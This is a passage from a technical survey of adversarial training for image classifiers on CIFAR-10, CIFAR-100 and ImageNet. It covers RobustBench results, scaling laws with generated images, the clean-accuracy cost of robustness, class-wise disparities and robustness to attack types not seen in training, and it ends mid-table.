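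Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all the improvements that other researchers had claimed for new forms of adversarial training. The scores on RobustBench are consistent with this conclusion. The network that Rice and colleagues trained with plain PGD and early stopping has 53.42% robust accuracy, slightly more than the TRADES entry's 53.08%, though their network is also wider.

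### Perturbing the weights as well as the image

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) tackles overfitting during training. It adds a second opponent, who may change the weights slightly:

min over θ of max over ‖v‖ ≤ γ‖θ‖ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f with weights θ + v, at x + δ; y) ].

Here v is the change to the weights, and γ limits it in each layer to a small fraction of the size of that layer's weights. For each batch, the trainer attacks the images as usual, then moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on those images. It computes the gradient there, restores the original weights, and updates them with that gradient. Training then favours weights that still work after small changes. The idea is that a solution which depends on very exact weights has probably adapted to the particular training images.

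With weight perturbation, a WideResNet-34-10 trained without extra images has 56.17% robust accuracy, 3.1 points more than the TRADES network of the same architecture. With extra images, the gain is only about 0.5 points. A WideResNet-28-10 scores 60.04% with weight perturbation, and a similar network scores 59.53% without it. The gain may shrink because extra images and weight perturbation both reduce overfitting, so weight perturbation has less to correct once extra images have been added.

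Debenedetti and colleagues also found that, without generated images, the accuracy of their networks depended heavily on the choice of loss and on whether they averaged the weights over the course of training, another common way to reduce overfitting. Adding generated images made these choices matter less and the size of the network matter more.

### More images, with or without labels

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, which is enough for high clean accuracy. But a robust network must also correctly classify every perturbation of an image within the attack budget, and it can learn to do this for the training images without learning to do it for new ones.

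The second term of TRADES doesn't contain the label y. It only penalises differences between the classifier's outputs before and after the attack, so a trainer can apply it to unlabelled photographs. Alternatively, an ordinary classifier can guess the labels, and the trainer treats the guesses as correct. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used guessed labels in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and their WideResNet-28-10 has 59.53% robust accuracy.

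The best comparison on the leaderboard comes from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), which trained the same architecture with and without extra photographs (the second and third rows of the table above). The photographs raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points and clean accuracy by 5.8.

From 2021, researchers replaced the photographs with images from diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, and can then produce new pictures by starting from pure noise and removing it in many small steps. The number of images matters, but so does their quality. These are RobustBench's results for a single architecture, WideResNet-28-10:

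| Year | Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 million | 87.33% | 60.73% |
| 2021 | 100 million | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| 2023 | 20 million, better generator | 92.44% | 67.31% |

The 2023 network, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, used a fifth as many images as the one before it and was 3.9 points more robust. It also trained for somewhat longer and with larger batches, so the generator may not account for all of the improvement.

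Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of the images better. They trained one vision transformer for 1,000 epochs at a time, changing only the share of generated images, and tested it with 40 steps of PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

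Generated images added almost 17 points, and with them the real images were hardly necessary. Bartoldson and colleagues likewise got 71.7% accuracy under AutoAttack from a network trained only on generated images.

Generated images probably help because the generator can produce endless plausible variations on what it has learned, even if it has no information about frogs and trucks beyond CIFAR-10. A classifier that sees each picture only a few times can't memorise how to resist attacks on it. If so, transformers should gain more than convolutional networks, because they overfit easily on small datasets.

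### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

If more and better images help, how far could they go? Bartoldson and colleagues tried to answer this with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs that predict the result of larger ones. They varied three things:

- **The size of the network:** eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights.
- **The number of generated images:** 5 million to 100 million, nearly always using each image once.
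- **The quality of the images:** seven generator settings, with a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) from 35.5 down to 1.65. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better.

All the networks were trained with TRADES and ten attack steps. An update took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, slightly less than under the K + 1 rule, because the attack steps don't need gradients for the weights. The study took more than 230 runs and over 10²² arithmetic operations.

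With N for the number of weights and D for the number of images, the main formula is

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images increases. E is the loss that remains however large the network and the image set become. Poor images raise both B and E, so a bad generator slows progress and also limits the final result. The formula also predicted the losses of networks trained on images from two generator settings that the researchers had not used to fit it.

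With good images, the network and dataset should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for the amount of computation used to train it. It reached 70.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, while a WideResNet-82-8 with 79 million weights reached 71.59% with the same amount of training computation.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect generated images. Getting close to that limit would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best GPUs of the time. The 73.71% network took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates across almost nine powers of ten. The limit also assumes WideResNets and the same training method throughout. I trust the 90% figure much less than the conclusion that scaling up the same method would take an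 impractical amount of computation.

### How people do on the same images

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether the ceiling came from the networks or from the test. They showed three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Assuming that people would label the other 7,371 images correctly, average human accuracy was 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling, and GPT-4's was 85.31%.

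They judged 727 of the images to be invalid, meaning that the attack had left no clear picture of the original class. In 39% of these, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people agreed with the network's wrong answer. A budget of 8/255 is meant to be too small to do this, but it is sometimes enough on a picture 32 pixels wide. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% and human accuracy is 96.46%.

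The agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. People scored about 64% on the 2,629 attacked images, which the researchers describe as 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. They therefore got between 11% and 15% of the unaltered versions wrong, and those errors account for three or four of the nine and a half points by which people fell short of a perfect score. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one aimed at the human visual system might lower human accuracy further. The researchers acknowledge that three judges, all from the research team, are a very small sample.

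The finding about invalid images still seems right to me, because readers can look at examples. It means 100% was never the correct target for this benchmark.

### What computation buys on its own

Debenedetti and colleagues came to a gloomier conclusion a few months earlier. They trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the loss, the size of the WideResNet, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training, and whether the training set included a million generated images. For each level of computation they took the best AutoAttack accuracy and fitted a curve:

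accuracy = C × (operations)^0.01.

With an exponent of 0.01, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which turns 60% into 61.4%. Electricity use rises almost in proportion to the computation. Going from 60% to 70% would take millions of times as much. (The exponent has only one significant digit, so this could be tens of thousands or trillions.)

But other researchers had already passed 70% without anything close to that increase, mostly because they used better images, which the curve doesn't account for. The best of the 320 networks scored 60.14%, and none was trained on more than a million generated images. When the team trained a statistical model to predict a network's accuracy from its settings, the most informative settings were the use of generated images, the loss, and the size of the network.

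The two studies therefore disagree less than it seems from their numbers. Adding computation to a fixed recipe improves accuracy under attack very little. Using more computation for both larger networks and many more good images adds a few points before that too becomes impractical. The studies share an author, Bhavya Kailkhura, so their agreement isn't entirely independent.

### Results since the last leaderboard entry

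In April 2026, RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table contained no entry published after 2024, so it can't show whether 73.71% is still the record. It probably isn't. Wu and colleagues report 74.97% under AutoAttack, with 95.76% clean accuracy, for a vision transformer with 302 million weights. (Their full table of results has 74.94%.)

They attribute the improvement to the architecture, and there is some evidence for this. Their smaller transformer, with 85 million weights, reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, while a WideResNet-70-16 with three times as many weights reached 70.69% with the same number of generated images and epochs. But this 0.6-point gap is within the sampling error of a 10,000-image test, and longer training contributed more to the improvement. The larger transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 epochs and gained nearly three points from a further 8,000. Bartoldson and colleagues also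 trained their record network for the equivalent of 10,000 epochs, so the fairest estimate of the transformer's advantage is its lead over that network, about 1.3 points. The transformer also used only a sixth as many different images.

Two methods from 2026 add a component to an adversarially trained network. In one, Gonçalves and colleagues insert a small module that learns to turn down the network's internal signals by varying amounts. During training, the module also produces a version with the signals turned up, as an example of what to avoid. With min–max training, the module raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28% on a ResNet-18 (11.4 million weights) and from 48.18% to 51.62% on a WideResNet-34-10 (46.6 million weights).

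These results improve on the team's own baselines, but 51.62% is well below the 56.17% that weight perturbation achieved on the same architecture in 2020. On the ResNet-18, the module added 9.5 points under 100 steps of PGD but only 3.0 under AutoAttack. A defence that helps much more against one gradient attack than against a varied set should be tested with an attack designed specifically for it.

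*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) reports an even higher figure, 76.4%, from replacing the last layer of the 73.71% network. The new layer compares an image's internal features with an average for each class and picks the class with the nearest average. Each average is based partly on the other images in the batch. Clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%.

The 76.4% figure isn't comparable with the leaderboard's because Wang used a purpose-built attack, under which the original network scores 74.1%. Wang acknowledges that the new layer obstructs gradients, and the attack includes substitute models and a black-box method to get around this. Still, MeanSparse also seemed to improve the same network until an attack designed for it removed the gain, so 76.4% should count as provisional until outsiders have tried to break the new defence.

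### CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, has risen in the same way but remains lower. In the April 2026 copy of RobustBench's table, a WideResNet-70-16 has 30.03% robust accuracy without extra images, 36.88% with extra photographs and 42.67% with 50 million generated images. Wu and colleagues report that their larger transformer has 44.07% robust accuracy and 82.45% clean accuracy, compared with 75.22% clean accuracy for the WideResNet trained with generated images.

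A training method from *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) raised a WideResNet-28-10's accuracy under attack from 30.98% to 36.20% with 50,000 generated images. The same architecture had already reached 38.83% in 2023 with 50 million generated images.

On ImageNet, at the usual budget of 4/255, Wang re-tested four published models on 5,000 images and found robust accuracies from 33.0% to 58.5%. Bunzel gives a range of 26% to 64% for 30 models, but the summary's upper limits may be unreliable because it also gives 64% as the highest CIFAR-10 result, ten points below the leaderboard's best. Only one of the 30 ImageNet models uses extra images. Wu and colleagues report that the top models are transformers, and *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites evidence that larger models are generally more robust on ImageNet.

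### Fine-tuning a classifier that already exists

Adversarial training can start from a pretrained network. In 2019, *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* trained a network on a larger dataset and then adapted it to CIFAR-10. The network, a WideResNet-28-10, reached 54.92% accuracy under attack, which was good for its time, although generated images have since proved more effective.

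Fine-tuning matters more for models that are too expensive to retrain. CLIP is an example. It learned from a huge collection of captioned pictures to turn images and text into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are close together when the text fits the image. To classify a picture, CLIP compares its embedding with those of the class names. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) developed a light form of adversarial fine-tuning, FARE, for the half of CLIP that processes images:

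min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖g(x + δ) − g₀(x)‖² ].

Here g₀ is the original image encoder and g is the one being trained. The attacker tries to alter the image so that its embedding under g moves away from the clean image's embedding under g₀, and training reduces that distance. Like the second term of TRADES, this training needs no labels. The class names keep their old embeddings, so the fine-tuned encoder can replace the original without changing the rest of the system.

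The protection this gives depends on the attack's perturbation budget. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about images using an encoder fine-tuned in this way. Letting the model do more computation before answering made it only slightly more robust under a large perturbation budget, but notably more robust when the budget was reduced to 16/255.

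## What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training takes more computation per update than ordinary training, and it usually makes a network less accurate on clean (unattacked) images. The size of this loss in accuracy is hard to find because most papers report a defended model's clean accuracy without an ordinary model's for comparison. Bunzel built VanillaBench to provide that comparison for all 186 defended models in four of RobustBench's tables.

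VanillaBench subtracts each model's clean accuracy from several baselines. Some come from public leaderboards of ordinary models: the best score, the median, the median of the top ten, and the best score up to the year in which the defended model appeared. Another baseline is an ordinary network with the same architecture, or a similar one. These are the average losses, in percentage points:

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against best ordinary model | Against leaderboard median | Against matched architecture | Exact matches only |
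|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 | 7.9 (41 models) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 (9 models) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 | 14.0 (10 models) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 (30 models) |

(The figures come from VanillaBench's tables, which some of its figure captions contradict.)

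The ten most robust models in each group lose less accuracy than the average model. They trail the best ordinary model by 5.9 points on CIFAR-10 with the ℓ∞ budget, 21.2 on CIFAR-100 and 13.1 on ImageNet. Only two of the 186 models beat their matched baselines, each by about 0.4 points.

### Why the baselines disagree

The best ordinary models use newer architectures than most defended ones, and many have trained on huge outside collections of images. The accuracy gap between defended models and the best ordinary ones is therefore partly due to differences unrelated to adversarial training. It is still the relevant figure for someone who could deploy any model. Comparing models from the same year changes the gap little, because ordinary CIFAR-10 models had already reached 99.37% accuracy by 2019.

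The leaderboard median depends on which models people happened to submit. Accuracies on the ImageNet leaderboard range from 38.1% to 91.0%, and the lowest come from models trained on only a few examples of each class. This is why the average accuracy loss on ImageNet is 17.9 points against the best model but only 9.5 against the median.

Comparing models with matched architectures is the closest to a controlled comparison, but 94 of the 184 matches are approximate. The WideResNet-70-16, for example, is matched with the much smaller WideResNet-40-8, which scores 95.34%. The WideResNet-28-10, also much smaller than the 70-16, scores 96.00%, so the comparison probably understates how much accuracy the large networks lose. The ImageNet matches are all exact, but their baselines come from an older training recipe, which also makes the loss look smaller. About a quarter of the CIFAR-10 models had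 additional training data, which can hide some of the loss.

The figure of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100 is probably too high, because Bunzel seems to have compared at least one CIFAR-100 model with a CIFAR-10 baseline. The most robust model in that group, a WideResNet-70-16, has 75.13% clean accuracy, which Bunzel lists as 20.21 points below its matched baseline. That baseline must be 95.34%, which is exactly the figure VanillaBench uses for this architecture on CIFAR-10. Compared with an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, which scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, the loss is 5.6 points. The average of 14.0 points for exact matches is safer, although it comes from only ten models.

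On CIFAR-10, one unusual model also widens the gap between the two averages. The five-layer network in RobustBench's table has 44.73% clean accuracy, 54.8 points below the best ordinary model. Including it raises the average gap to the best ordinary model from 11.6 to 12.0 points, but doesn't affect the architecture-matched average because it has no match.

For a typical ℓ∞ model on CIFAR-10, adversarial training itself seems to lower clean accuracy by about eight points, and the rest of the twelve-point loss comes mostly from using an older kind of network. If an ordinary model misclassifies every attacked image, the break-even formula given earlier implies that adversarial training raises overall accuracy once attackers alter more than about 12% of the images for a 7.6-point loss, or about 18% for a 12.0-point loss.

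### An argument that the conflict is unavoidable

The loss of accuracy could be due to a flaw in present training methods, or it could be unavoidable for any robust classifier. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it can be unavoidable. They constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust, however much data it learns from.

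Each example has a label, +1 or −1 with equal chance, and two kinds of features:

- One reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time.
- A large number d of weak features are random numbers from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The centre of the curve is slightly above zero (at η) if the label is +1, and slightly below (at −η) if it is −1.

With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.87% of the time. To achieve high clean accuracy, a classifier should therefore use the weak features and can ignore the reliable one.

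An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can move each weak feature against the label and shift the centre of their average from 0.03 to −0.03. The accuracy of the classifier that uses this average then falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The reliable feature keeps its sign, because the attack can only move a value of 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only this feature scores 95% with or without the attack.

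No combination of the features can reach 99% accuracy on both unaltered and attacked examples. Suppose the reliable feature points to +1 and the weak ones to −1. The example may be an unaltered −1 whose reliable feature is wrong, or a +1 whose weak features the attacker has reversed. The two look the same, so the classifier has to treat them alike. Such conflicts, in either direction, make up 5% of unaltered examples and 95% of attacked ones. To reach 99% clean accuracy, the classifier can follow the reliable feature in at most a fifth of the conflicts, since a fifth of 5% is 1%. It then classifies at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%, of attacked examples correctly.

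In general, if the reliable feature is right with probability p, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has

robust accuracy ≤ δ × p/(1 − p).

With p = 0.95, a classifier with 95% clean accuracy can reach at most 95% accuracy under attack, and one with 96% clean accuracy can reach at most 76%. Each further percentage point of clean accuracy lowers this limit by another 19 points.

The proof concerns an invented task, so Tsipras and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in real images. On MNIST, an ordinary linear classifier gave weight to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored them. They also got a robust classifier without adversarial training by using only the more informative pixels. Adding the weaker pixels back raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. Adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were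 few training images, much as other ways of varying the training data do, but lowered it once the training set was large enough.

### The reply that image classes are far apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, answered that real images don't have the property that makes the invented task impossible. In that task the bell curves have no limits, so examples of the two classes can lie arbitrarily close together, and the bound applies only if the attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between the two class centres. Yang and colleagues measured how close the classes come in four image datasets, using the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class:

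| Dataset | Smallest distance, test images | Smallest distance, training images | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

(The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.)

A distance of 0.212 means that any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 steps in some pixel value. An attacker who moves each image towards the other by the usual 8 steps reduces that difference by only 16 steps.

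If classes are this far apart, a robust and perfectly accurate classifier exists. It measures the distance from a picture to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An unaltered picture of a frog is at distance 0 from the frog class and at least 0.212 from the nearest truck. After an attack with a budget of 0.031, it is at most 0.031 from the frog class and at least 0.181 from the nearest truck, so the label stays the same.

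This classifier needs every frog image in advance, including those in the test set. A practical version can only compare a new picture with the training images, and *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) puts the clean accuracy of such nearest-neighbour classifiers on CIFAR-10 at about 35%. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes the general point with a theorem about a family of tasks. For these tasks, a perfectly robust classifier always exists and a simple learner always finds a classifier with perfect clean accuracy, but the paper argues that these two facts are not enough to make a robust classifier learnable from data.

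Yang and colleagues accept that training falls short of the accuracy and robustness a classifier could have, and they blame the training methods. On CIFAR-10, their adversarially trained network labelled 99.84% of clean training images correctly but only 83.51% of clean test images. Under a ten-step PGD attack, the gap between training and test accuracy was 50 points. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES at β = 6, dropout raised robust accuracy from 48.58% to 52.32% and left clean accuracy about the same. With the plain min–max loss, it raised clean accuracy from 83.51% to 85.20% but slightly lowered robust accuracy. Dropout therefore helps, but much of the lost accuracy remains unrecovered.

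The two results are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict in principle, and Yang and colleagues showed that the distances between benchmark images don't make this conflict unavoidable. However, Bartoldson and colleagues found hundreds of CIFAR-10 test images that no longer clearly showed their original class after an attack of 8/255, even though the attack can't have brought any of them within attack range of a real training image of another class. Pixel distance is a poor measure of what a picture looks like, so some conflict may remain for images that were ambiguous before the attack.

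Later results support Yang and colleagues on the practical question. When Wu and colleagues increased the share of generated training images from none to 90%, clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD each rose by 17 points. If the conflict in Tsipras and colleagues' task were the main cause of the loss, more data should not have helped this much.

### Mixing an ordinary and a robust classifier

Instead of training one network to do both jobs, Bai, Anderson and colleagues average the probabilities of two finished networks. If g(x) is the output of an ordinary classifier and h(x) that of a robust one, the mixture is

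(1 − α)·g(x) + α·h(x),

with α between 0.5 and 1. This looks unpromising, because an attacker can make the ordinary network wrong with nearly 100% confidence. The mixture works because robust networks tend to be confident when they are right and hesitant when they are wrong.

Suppose the mixture gives the robust network a weight of α = 0.6 and the ordinary network 0.4. An attacker alters an image of a frog so that the ordinary network gives "truck" 100%, while the robust network gives "frog" 90% and "truck" 5%. The mixture gives "frog" 54% and "truck" 43%, which is still correct. On an unaltered image of another frog, the ordinary network gives "frog" 98% and "truck" 2%, but the robust network gives "frog" 30% and "truck" 60%. The mixture gives "frog" 57% and "truck" 37%, so the ordinary network's output compensates for the robust network's error.

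An attacker who fools the ordinary network can add at most that network's full weight, 1 − α, to a wrong class. The mixture therefore keeps the robust network's answer as long as that answer leads every other class by more than (1 − α)/α (0.67 in this example) in the robust network's output, under every perturbation within the attack budget. In a test on CIFAR-10, a robust ResNet-18's average lead was 0.77 on attacked images that it labelled correctly and 0.43 on clean images that it got wrong.

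Adaptive smoothing, the full method, adds a third network that uses the internal signals of the other two to choose α for each image. An attacker can then try to lower α, which gives the vulnerable network more weight. Bai and colleagues therefore trained the third network on attacks designed to lower α, and added the same goal to AutoAttack for one of their tests. With small networks on CIFAR-100, the mixture correctly labelled 1,173 more of the 10,000 clean images than the robust network alone, but 404 fewer under AutoAttack.

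*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) removes the need for the third network by keeping α fixed and exaggerating the difference in the robust network's confidence. It rescales that network's scores, pushes the small ones towards zero and raises the rest to a power, so that a large lead for the top class grows and a small one shrinks. Three numbers control this transformation. Once the attacked images are ready, a search over 512 combinations finds these numbers and the matching α within seconds. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was 7.86 points higher than that of the best single robust model of the time, while accuracy under attack was 0.87 points lower.

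These are the CIFAR-10 results at 8/255, next to two single networks from the last section:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing | 95.23% | 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues' larger transformer | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Adaptive smoothing loses the least clean accuracy of any CIFAR-10 model in VanillaBench's ℓ∞ group, scoring 4.27 points below the best ordinary model. Bunzel attributes this result to MixedNUTS, but the number fits adaptive smoothing's clean accuracy of 95.23%. MixedNUTS is 1.5 points more accurate than Bartoldson and colleagues' network on clean images and 4.0 points less accurate on attacked ones, so it makes fewer mistakes as long as attackers alter less than about 27% of the images.

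The transformer, a single network, is better than both mixtures on both measures. Mixing may still be useful because it works with already trained networks and lets the owner change α at any time without retraining. However, every image has to pass through at least two networks.

### Weaker attacks on borderline images

Other researchers try to reduce the loss of accuracy during training, often by treating images near the boundary between two classes differently. They have disagreed about whether to give these images more weight or less. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this by varying the strength of the training attack for one group of images at a time. They counted an image as borderline if the network labelled it correctly but a change of 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual budget, could fool the network.

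Weakening the training attack on borderline images hardly affected the network's robustness, and a suitable strength improved its clean accuracy. Weakening the attack on other images made the network much less robust. Full-strength attacks on borderline images therefore seem to reduce clean accuracy without improving robustness. One plausible reason is that they make the network bend its decision boundary around individual training images in ways that don't carry over to new ones.

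Their method, RAAT, uses a fixed, weaker attack for borderline images and adds a second term to the loss. To compute this term, RAAT makes two varied copies of an image, for instance by cropping it differently, attacks both and blends the results. The term penalises differences between the network's output for this blend and the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies. This is meant to make the network's internal representation change gradually as the image does, as long as the label stays the same. The researchers report a better combination of clean and robust accuracy than 14 related methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a smaller version of ImageNet. The largest network they used was a WideResNet-28-10, so it is unclear how much RAAT would add to the big networks at the top of the leaderboard, where training on millions of generated images has already reduced overfitting.

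### Some classes pay much more than others

An average loss of eight points can hide a loss of more than twenty for one class. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD training and compared the classes. CIFAR-10 has equally many pictures of each class, so a shortage of examples can't explain the differences. Their error rates, turned into accuracies, give these figures for the two hardest and the two easiest classes:

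| Class | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, PGD training | Accuracy under PGD | Recovered share | Break-even attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 88.7% | 65.2% | 17.3% | 19.5% | 58% |
| Dog | 90.0% | 73.1% | 33.6% | 37.3% | 33% |
| Ship | 96.5% | 93.6% | 59.2% | 61.3% | 5% |
| Car | 98.2% | 93.9% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 6% |

Without PGD training, the network misclassified every attacked image in all four classes. For cars, PGD training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.3 points and restored two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. For cats, it lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 23.5 points and restored a fifth of the lost accuracy, so it reduces total mistakes only if attackers alter more than half of the pictures.

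Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of two classes that have bell-shaped distributions, one more spread out than the other. The spread-out class is harder even for an ordinary classifier. An attacker can move every example towards the other class, so a robust classifier has to act as if the two centres were closer together. The boundary that makes the fewest mistakes under attack therefore lies nearer to the spread-out class, which lowers clean accuracy on that class and slightly raises it on the other. In the experiment, cars and ships also lost some clean accuracy, so the model explains why some classes lose more than others but not the whole loss.

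*Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020) also found that adversarial training widens the gaps between classes on balanced data. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) compared six datasets and found that robust accuracy differed between classes by up to 40 or 50 points on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two similar datasets, and by up to 80 points on ImageNet. Even on MNIST, where overall robust accuracy was above 95%, the gap reached 6 points.

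The usual remedies focus training on the classes the model classifies least accurately. Xu and colleagues limit how far any class's error may exceed the average, and raise the weight of classes that go over the limit. They control errors on clean images separately from errors that appear only under attack. Other methods adjust the strength of the training attack for each class or optimise the worst class directly. All of them require a new training run, and *GF-Score* (2026) points out that they don't help someone who has to check a finished model.

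This check needs enough test images of each class. CIFAR-100 has only 100 per class, so a measured robust accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about nine points, and the lowest of the 100 class scores will be low partly by chance. For this reason, *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) reports the average of the worst tenth of the classes on CIFAR-100. It reports the single worst class only on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class. It also divides the standard deviation of the class accuracies by their mean, so the same spread counts as worse in a model with lower average robustness.

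## Attacks that the training did not include

Nearly all the robust accuracies reported so far were measured against attacks that used the same norm and budget as the training. Real attackers have no reason to keep to these limits. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the kind of image change that the trainer chose, but it does not limit the loss on other kinds.

### A box and a ball in 3,072 dimensions

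On CIFAR-10, the usual ℓ∞ budget lets each of an image's 3,072 values change by up to 8/255 (0.031), so the permitted changes form a box. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5, also common, permits a ball of that radius. In 3,072 dimensions, the corners of the box are 55 times as far from the centre as the middles of its faces, compared with 1.4 times for the corners and sides of a square. The corners are therefore 1.74 from the centre, more than three times the radius of the ball, and a random point in the box is typically about 1.0 from the centre.

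The ℓ2 ball also includes changes that the ℓ∞ box excludes. An attacker can use the whole ℓ2 budget on one pixel value and change it by 127 of the 255 steps, while the box allows only 8. Under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, a budget of 12 is enough to change twelve values from 0 to 255, or all 3,072 values by about one step.

Protection against one norm can even reduce protection against another. Take two linear classifiers that both give an image a score of 0.4, where a positive score is correct. One spreads its weights evenly, with a size of 0.01 for every value. The other takes a single pixel value, here 0.9, and subtracts 0.5. An attacker can lower their scores by these amounts:

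| Classifier | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ2, 0.5 | ℓ1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 0.96 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| One pixel value | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Any reduction above 0.4 changes the label. The first classifier therefore fails only under the ℓ∞ attack, and the second fails only under the other two attacks.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that such a conflict can be total. They used the invented task of Tsipras and colleagues, in which a small ℓ∞ change reverses all the weak features, and added a second attack, an ℓ1 change of size 2 that reverses the reliable feature. When the two kinds of feature disagree, the classifier can't tell which attack was used. Any answer that is right after one attack is wrong after the other, so average accuracy under the two attacks can't exceed 50%, the level of guessing. The measurements below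 show a milder form of this conflict on real images.

### A larger budget

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at five ℓ∞ budgets and tested each version at all five with 20 steps of PGD:

| Training budget | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09% | 57.86% | 8.94% | 0.14% | 0.00% |
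| 1/255 | 93.09% | 86.80% | 76.80% | 51.01% | 20.50% |
| 2/255 | 91.11% | 85.81% | 79.28% | 61.39% | 28.68% |
| 4/255 | 88.51% | 83.92% | 78.61% | 65.51% | 36.57% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 80.27% | 75.82% | 65.71% | 43.10% |

Accuracy declines gradually as perturbations grow beyond the size used in training. The model trained at 8/255 is the most accurate against attacks at 8/255, but against attacks at 1/255 it is 6.5 points less accurate than the model trained at 1/255.

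The simplest compromise, drawing a random budget for each attack during training, gave 87.59% accuracy on clean images and 39.21% at 8/255. Hou and Liu instead give the network the budget as an extra input. A small module converts the budget into a scaling factor and an offset for each channel of the network's internal signals, so one set of weights can behave like several specialised networks. With 4.6% more parameters, this network scored 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% at 8/255, and it slightly outperformed the best specialised version at every budget above zero.

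The result is less consistent on other data. On Tiny-ImageNet, a WideResNet-28-10 of this kind scored 21.82% at 8/255, while a specialised one scored 39.61%. Whoever deploys such a model also has to choose a value for the input without knowing the attacker's budget.

### Other norms, rotation, colour and weather

The table below collects drops in accuracy on CIFAR-10 from three studies. The third, *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), tests attacks including StAdv, which bends the image slightly by moving pixels, and ReColor, which shifts the image's colours.

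| Study and network | Training attack | Accuracy under it | New attack | Accuracy |
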